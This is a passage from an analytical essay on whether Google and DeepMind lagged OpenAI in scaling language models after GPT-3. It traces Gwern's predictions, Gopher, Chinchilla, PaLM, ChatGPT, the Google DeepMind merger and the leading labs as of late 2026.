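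The decision not to run a test is harder to defend. The commenter on Jones's post wanted Google to stake a billion dollars on a 70% chance of a trillion-dollar technology, a bet that would break even at a probability of only 0.1%. But the commenter had not worked out the 70% from any evidence, and the break-even argument would justify too many bets. Google could probably find a great many ideas with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth a trillion dollars, and it cannot spend a billion on each.

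GPT-3 was far cheaper than that. At Jones's estimate of its cost, Google could have paid for fifty such experiments with less than 4% of its annual research budget. It could have funded one on scaling without believing in the idea, as long as it ranked scaling among the fifty most promising long shots available. That should have been easy with Shazeer on the staff and GPT-2 in the news. If Luan is right, the real constraint was chips and people's time, which are harder to find than money, but somebody at Google could have decided to set them aside.

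The same reasoning applies to DeepMind. *Book Review*, a blogger's 2026 review of Mallaby's book, defends Hassabis for spreading his bets in later years, on the grounds that the current way of building AI may not be the last. That policy is sensible for a lab that doesn't know which approach will work, but it is also a reason to bet on a large language model, and in 2019 DeepMind had a good deal of money and no comparable project.

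Google's executives misjudged the demand for a chatbot, and so did OpenAI, despite its later success. Brockman told Stratechery that before ChatGPT came out, the company had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use it. He expected the next model, GPT-4, to matter more and thought of ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the servers ready.

### The bets that failed

All of these people are answering questions about GPT-3 because it worked. This creates a selection problem, since researchers and journalists seldom look for contrarian bets that fail.

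Suppose a hundred companies each stake everything on an idea most experts reject, and five succeed. A historian who interviews the five successful founders will hear about conviction every time. The other ninety-five founders were just as convinced, but nobody interviews them. A large company that turned down all hundred ideas would have been right ninety-five times, but people would write about the five it got wrong.

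Whether the large company chose badly depends on how much the successes were worth. If each bet costs 1 unit and each success returns 10, backing all hundred costs 100 and brings in 50. If each success returns 30, backing them all brings in 150, and the company should have done so. GPT-3 shows that a success can be extremely valuable, but nobody can say whether Google's general caution was a mistake without knowing how many equally bold ideas failed.

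In his talk at Stanford, Brin also described the opposite mistake, releasing a product too early. When a student asked how to avoid repeating past errors, he gave the example of Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles. He said he had thought he was the next Steve Jobs and had tried to sell the product before it was cheap or polished enough. He advised developing an idea for longer before showing it to the world. Anyone at Google who followed that advice would have been slower to release a chatbot.

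Dean once made a bet on scale that failed. As an undergraduate in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training neural networks across many processors, and he thought 32 processors would be enough to train "really awesome neural nets". He was right that networks needed more compute, but, as he told Patel, they needed about a million times more to work on real problems, and that took nearly twenty years. A company that had staked its money on his idea in 1990 would very probably have gone bankrupt, even though it shared OpenAI's conviction.

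## Did the rivals stay behind, as Gwern expected?

DeepMind had a language model larger than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but it kept the model secret for another year and never released it as a product. Whether the rivals stayed behind therefore depends on what one counts: training a model, publishing it or letting the public use it.

### DeepMind's unpublished model

The model was Gopher, a Transformer with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind announced it on its website on 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Some other language models were already larger by then (Fortune, 2021). Clark (2021), in *Import AI 277*, called Gopher DeepMind's response to GPT-3 and put the lab in a club that already included Microsoft and the Chinese companies Inspur and Huawei.

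The technical paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), gives a much earlier date. Its model card (a standard summary of a model's purpose and limits) gives Gopher's date as December 2020 and lists 920 hours of training in November and December of that year. That is just over 38 days, so training must have begun by 23 November. On 26 October, Gwern had pointed out that nobody had yet produced a new dense model above 17 billion parameters. DeepMind started training one 16 times that size at most four weeks later.

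DeepMind used 4,096 of Google's own AI chips for this. Rae and colleagues reported compute equivalent to about 7,300 petaflop/s-days, twice GPT-3's 3,640. That total includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. Without them, it is about 1.5 times GPT-3's.

The project's start date is less clear, which matters because Gwern's most precise claim was that neither lab had anything like GPT-3 under way in mid-2020. The team collected its data over several months of 2020, but did not gather the web pages that made up almost half of the training mix until November. It also had to write software to divide the network among thousands of chips, so work had probably started by early autumn, and perhaps by the summer. Jack Rae, who led the project, said in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, that he had been working on models of 100 billion parameters or more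 about six years earlier. That would mean 2019, before GPT-3, but he was clearly giving a rough number. Gwern was almost certainly right that DeepMind had no finished model in mid-2020, but people there may already have been working on one.

Gwern was also wrong about how DeepMind would react. DeepMind trained a bigger version of GPT-3 within seven months, which a lab too stubborn to learn from GPT-3 would not have done. The speed fits the milder explanation that DeepMind was willing to run the experiment once somebody else had shown it was worth running.

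DeepMind had not necessarily adopted the strong scaling hypothesis, though. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, and it beat earlier language models on about 81% of those where they could compare results. When they compared it with their own smaller models, size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking and less with logic and mathematics. They thought reasoning might still emerge in larger models. But they also called the plain Transformer "likely a transitory stage" and pointed to another DeepMind system, which looked up relevant passages in its training text. That system had 7 billion parameters and performed about as well as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute. They were still looking for better algorithms, as Gwern had said DeepMind did, but they now had a very large language model to compare them with.

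DeepMind had not yet announced any of this when Gwern wrote in 2021 that nobody had gone far beyond GPT-3 because no one at the relevant companies "truly believes in scaling". Even Gopher did not go far beyond GPT-3, with only 1.6 times as many parameters. But Gwern was inferring the labs' beliefs from what they had published, and Gopher had already existed inside DeepMind for months.

### Chinchilla and PaLM

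Gopher turned out to have too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann, who had also worked on Gopher, published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a lab that doubles one must halve the other to use the same compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a lab with ten times the compute would use about five times the parameters but only twice the data. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

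Much of the disagreement came from when the losses were measured. A training program usually makes large changes to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end, and a model reaches its best loss only once the changes are small. Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through long runs, which made training on a small amount of data look worse than it is. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data seemed to grow only slowly as budgets rose.

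Hoffmann's team also fitted a new formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third 0.25, so extra data would have helped it far more than extra parameters.

To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula predicts a small drop in loss, from 1.99 to 1.94, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

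| Model | Built by | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 |

Believers in either scaling hypothesis could cite Chinchilla as support. It showed that a lab could get more from each additional unit of compute than Kaplan and colleagues had thought, which made further scaling more attractive. But it also beat a model four times its size without using more compute, because researchers had found a better way to train it.

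A week later, Google published PaLM. Researchers at Google Brain, the lab Gwern had called too practical for expensive speculation, had helped to build it. Training PaLM took about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, eight times as much as GPT-3. On roughly a quarter of the tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection, PaLM did much better than its builders would have predicted from the smaller versions, which is the kind of jump the strong hypothesis predicts.

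By then organisations beyond "the usual suspects" had also started to scale, which Gwern had proposed as an indicator of change. Inspur and Huawei had not been on the list, and neither had AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that built a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in 2021.

### How Gwern revised the account

In a 2022 comment, Gwern wrote that both of Google's labs had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Gwern found this unsurprising, given how many impressive results had followed GPT-3. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 essay, in which Gwern described the rivals as too set in their ways to change course in time. By 2022, Gwern thought top-down constraints were probably the bigger problem. Neither lab seemed able to release products, and researchers kept leaving for startups where they could. This account is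 much closer to what Luan, Nemade and other former insiders later described.

In May 2022, Gwern looked two years ahead in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. The companies would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and startups would produce the striking applications. Gwern later added a note calling this "the most important wrong prediction".

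Gwern made that mistake in the 2022 essay, when predicting that the rivals would not release their large models. In 2020, Gwern had doubted that they would build such models at all. The 2022 prediction was right for about six months. It also matched Google's conduct at the time, since Google's executives had refused to release Meena and DeepMind had ruled out making Gopher public.

### ChatGPT and the merger

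OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved InstructGPT (GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page. Ordinary people could now try the model for themselves, and a great many did, though OpenAI had not made another hundredfold increase in size.

Google responded within months, releasing its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The blogger who defended Hassabis for spreading his bets wrote in *Book Review* that Google had been both too slow and too fast, because Bard came out late and was still unreliable. In April, Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Another blogger's *Book Review* of the same biography reports that Hassabis told Mallaby around that time that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The new lab's main task was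 Gemini, a family of models meant to compete with ChatGPT. Google announced the first of them that December.

Gwern says the merger ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could play games, control a robot arm and hold a conversation. He had expected a larger successor to Gato to be one of the most important projects of the following two years.

It also changed how Google assigned its researchers. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis brought in "strike teams", an idea he took from video game development. Researchers worked on shared code towards a result that managers had chosen. This was nearly the opposite of the market for chips that Luan remembered at Google Brain.

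In 2020, Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. None did publicly, and DeepMind's private response was fast but not especially large. The Sputnik moment came two and a half years later, with ChatGPT. An October 2025 editor's note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. This slightly overstates GPT-3's role, since it took a popular product to set off the race. But the note acknowledges that the essay's introduction was wrong to call an arms race unlikely.

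### How Google caught up

Google needed almost two more years to produce a model that many people considered the best. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said that Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, was the first Google model that he and many other observers would rank first on many important measures. He had given it a research project's entire code, about 400,000 tokens, and was amazed by how well the model kept track of it. Labenz is only one enthusiast, but TBPN Digest also reports that Gemini outranked OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years of the merger.

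If "too late" meant that OpenAI's lead would become permanent, Gwern was wrong. The weaker prediction that rivals would need years to catch up was more accurate. DeepMind was at most seven months behind in training a model larger than GPT-3 and eighteen months behind in publishing one, but nearly five years passed between the GPT-3 paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro. During that time OpenAI became the company most people associated with AI.

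The way Google caught up also makes the result a poor test of the strong scaling hypothesis. Rae, who by then led Google's work on "thinking" models, told Labenz that the company had relied more and more on reinforcement learning to improve Gemini's reasoning. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A thinking model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it can use more compute on harder questions, which researchers call test-time compute.

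Google assembled a group to work on this in autumn 2024. Rae said the group was finding what felt like breakthroughs within about a month, and Google released a first experimental model in December. He thought Google had found it easy to start because it was already comfortable applying reinforcement learning to language models. DeepMind had built its reputation on reinforcement learning, and that expertise, which had seemed irrelevant when GPT-3 came out, was now an advantage.

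A believer in the strong hypothesis can reply that these methods are also simple and improve with more compute. Gwern had never claimed that next-word prediction would be enough on its own, and in 2020 imagined a huge Transformer inside an agent trained on thousands of tasks by reinforcement learning. But Rae described steady progress from many separate improvements, with nobody sure in advance which would work. That sounds more like the piecemeal search that Gwern attributed to DeepMind, except that the researchers now start from a very large language model.

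### The labs in late 2026

Google's lead did not last. The blogger who criticised Bard wrote in August 2026 that Google's best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was six months old and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies had overtaken it. The blogger expected a "slow slide into irrelevance", which already looks too gloomy because Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models.

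Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the leading labs. The lead has changed hands at least twice since ChatGPT. Google took it from OpenAI and later lost it, so the ranking at any one moment is weak evidence of which lab had the right theory in 2020.

Anthropic's position raises the question of whether the conviction Gwern admired belonged to OpenAI or to particular people there. Dario Amodei, one of the two believers Gwern had named, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. His co-founders included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were listed first and second on the scaling laws paper, and Jack Clark, who wrote about Gopher in his newsletter. These people evidently took their belief and their know-how with them.

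But OpenAI released ChatGPT after Amodei's group had left, and it is still one of the leading labs two years after Sutskever left in 2024. By 2021 a lab no longer needed unusual conviction to scale up language models, because GPT-3 had already worked. Anthropic's success is therefore better evidence that its founders were good at building large models than that they were the only people who believed in such models.

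DeepMind had such people as well. According to AI Engineer's speaker biography *Jack Rae*, Rae later co-led the first stage of Gemini's training, in which the model learns to predict text, and then joined Meta. Arthur Mensch, another author of the Gopher paper, co-founded the French company Mistral, and two more, Igor Babuschkin and Toby Pohlen, helped found Elon Musk's xAI.

Shazeer is the clearest case of someone whose belief in scale was not enough without an organisation's support, because he could not get enough chips at Google. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back to work on Gemini.
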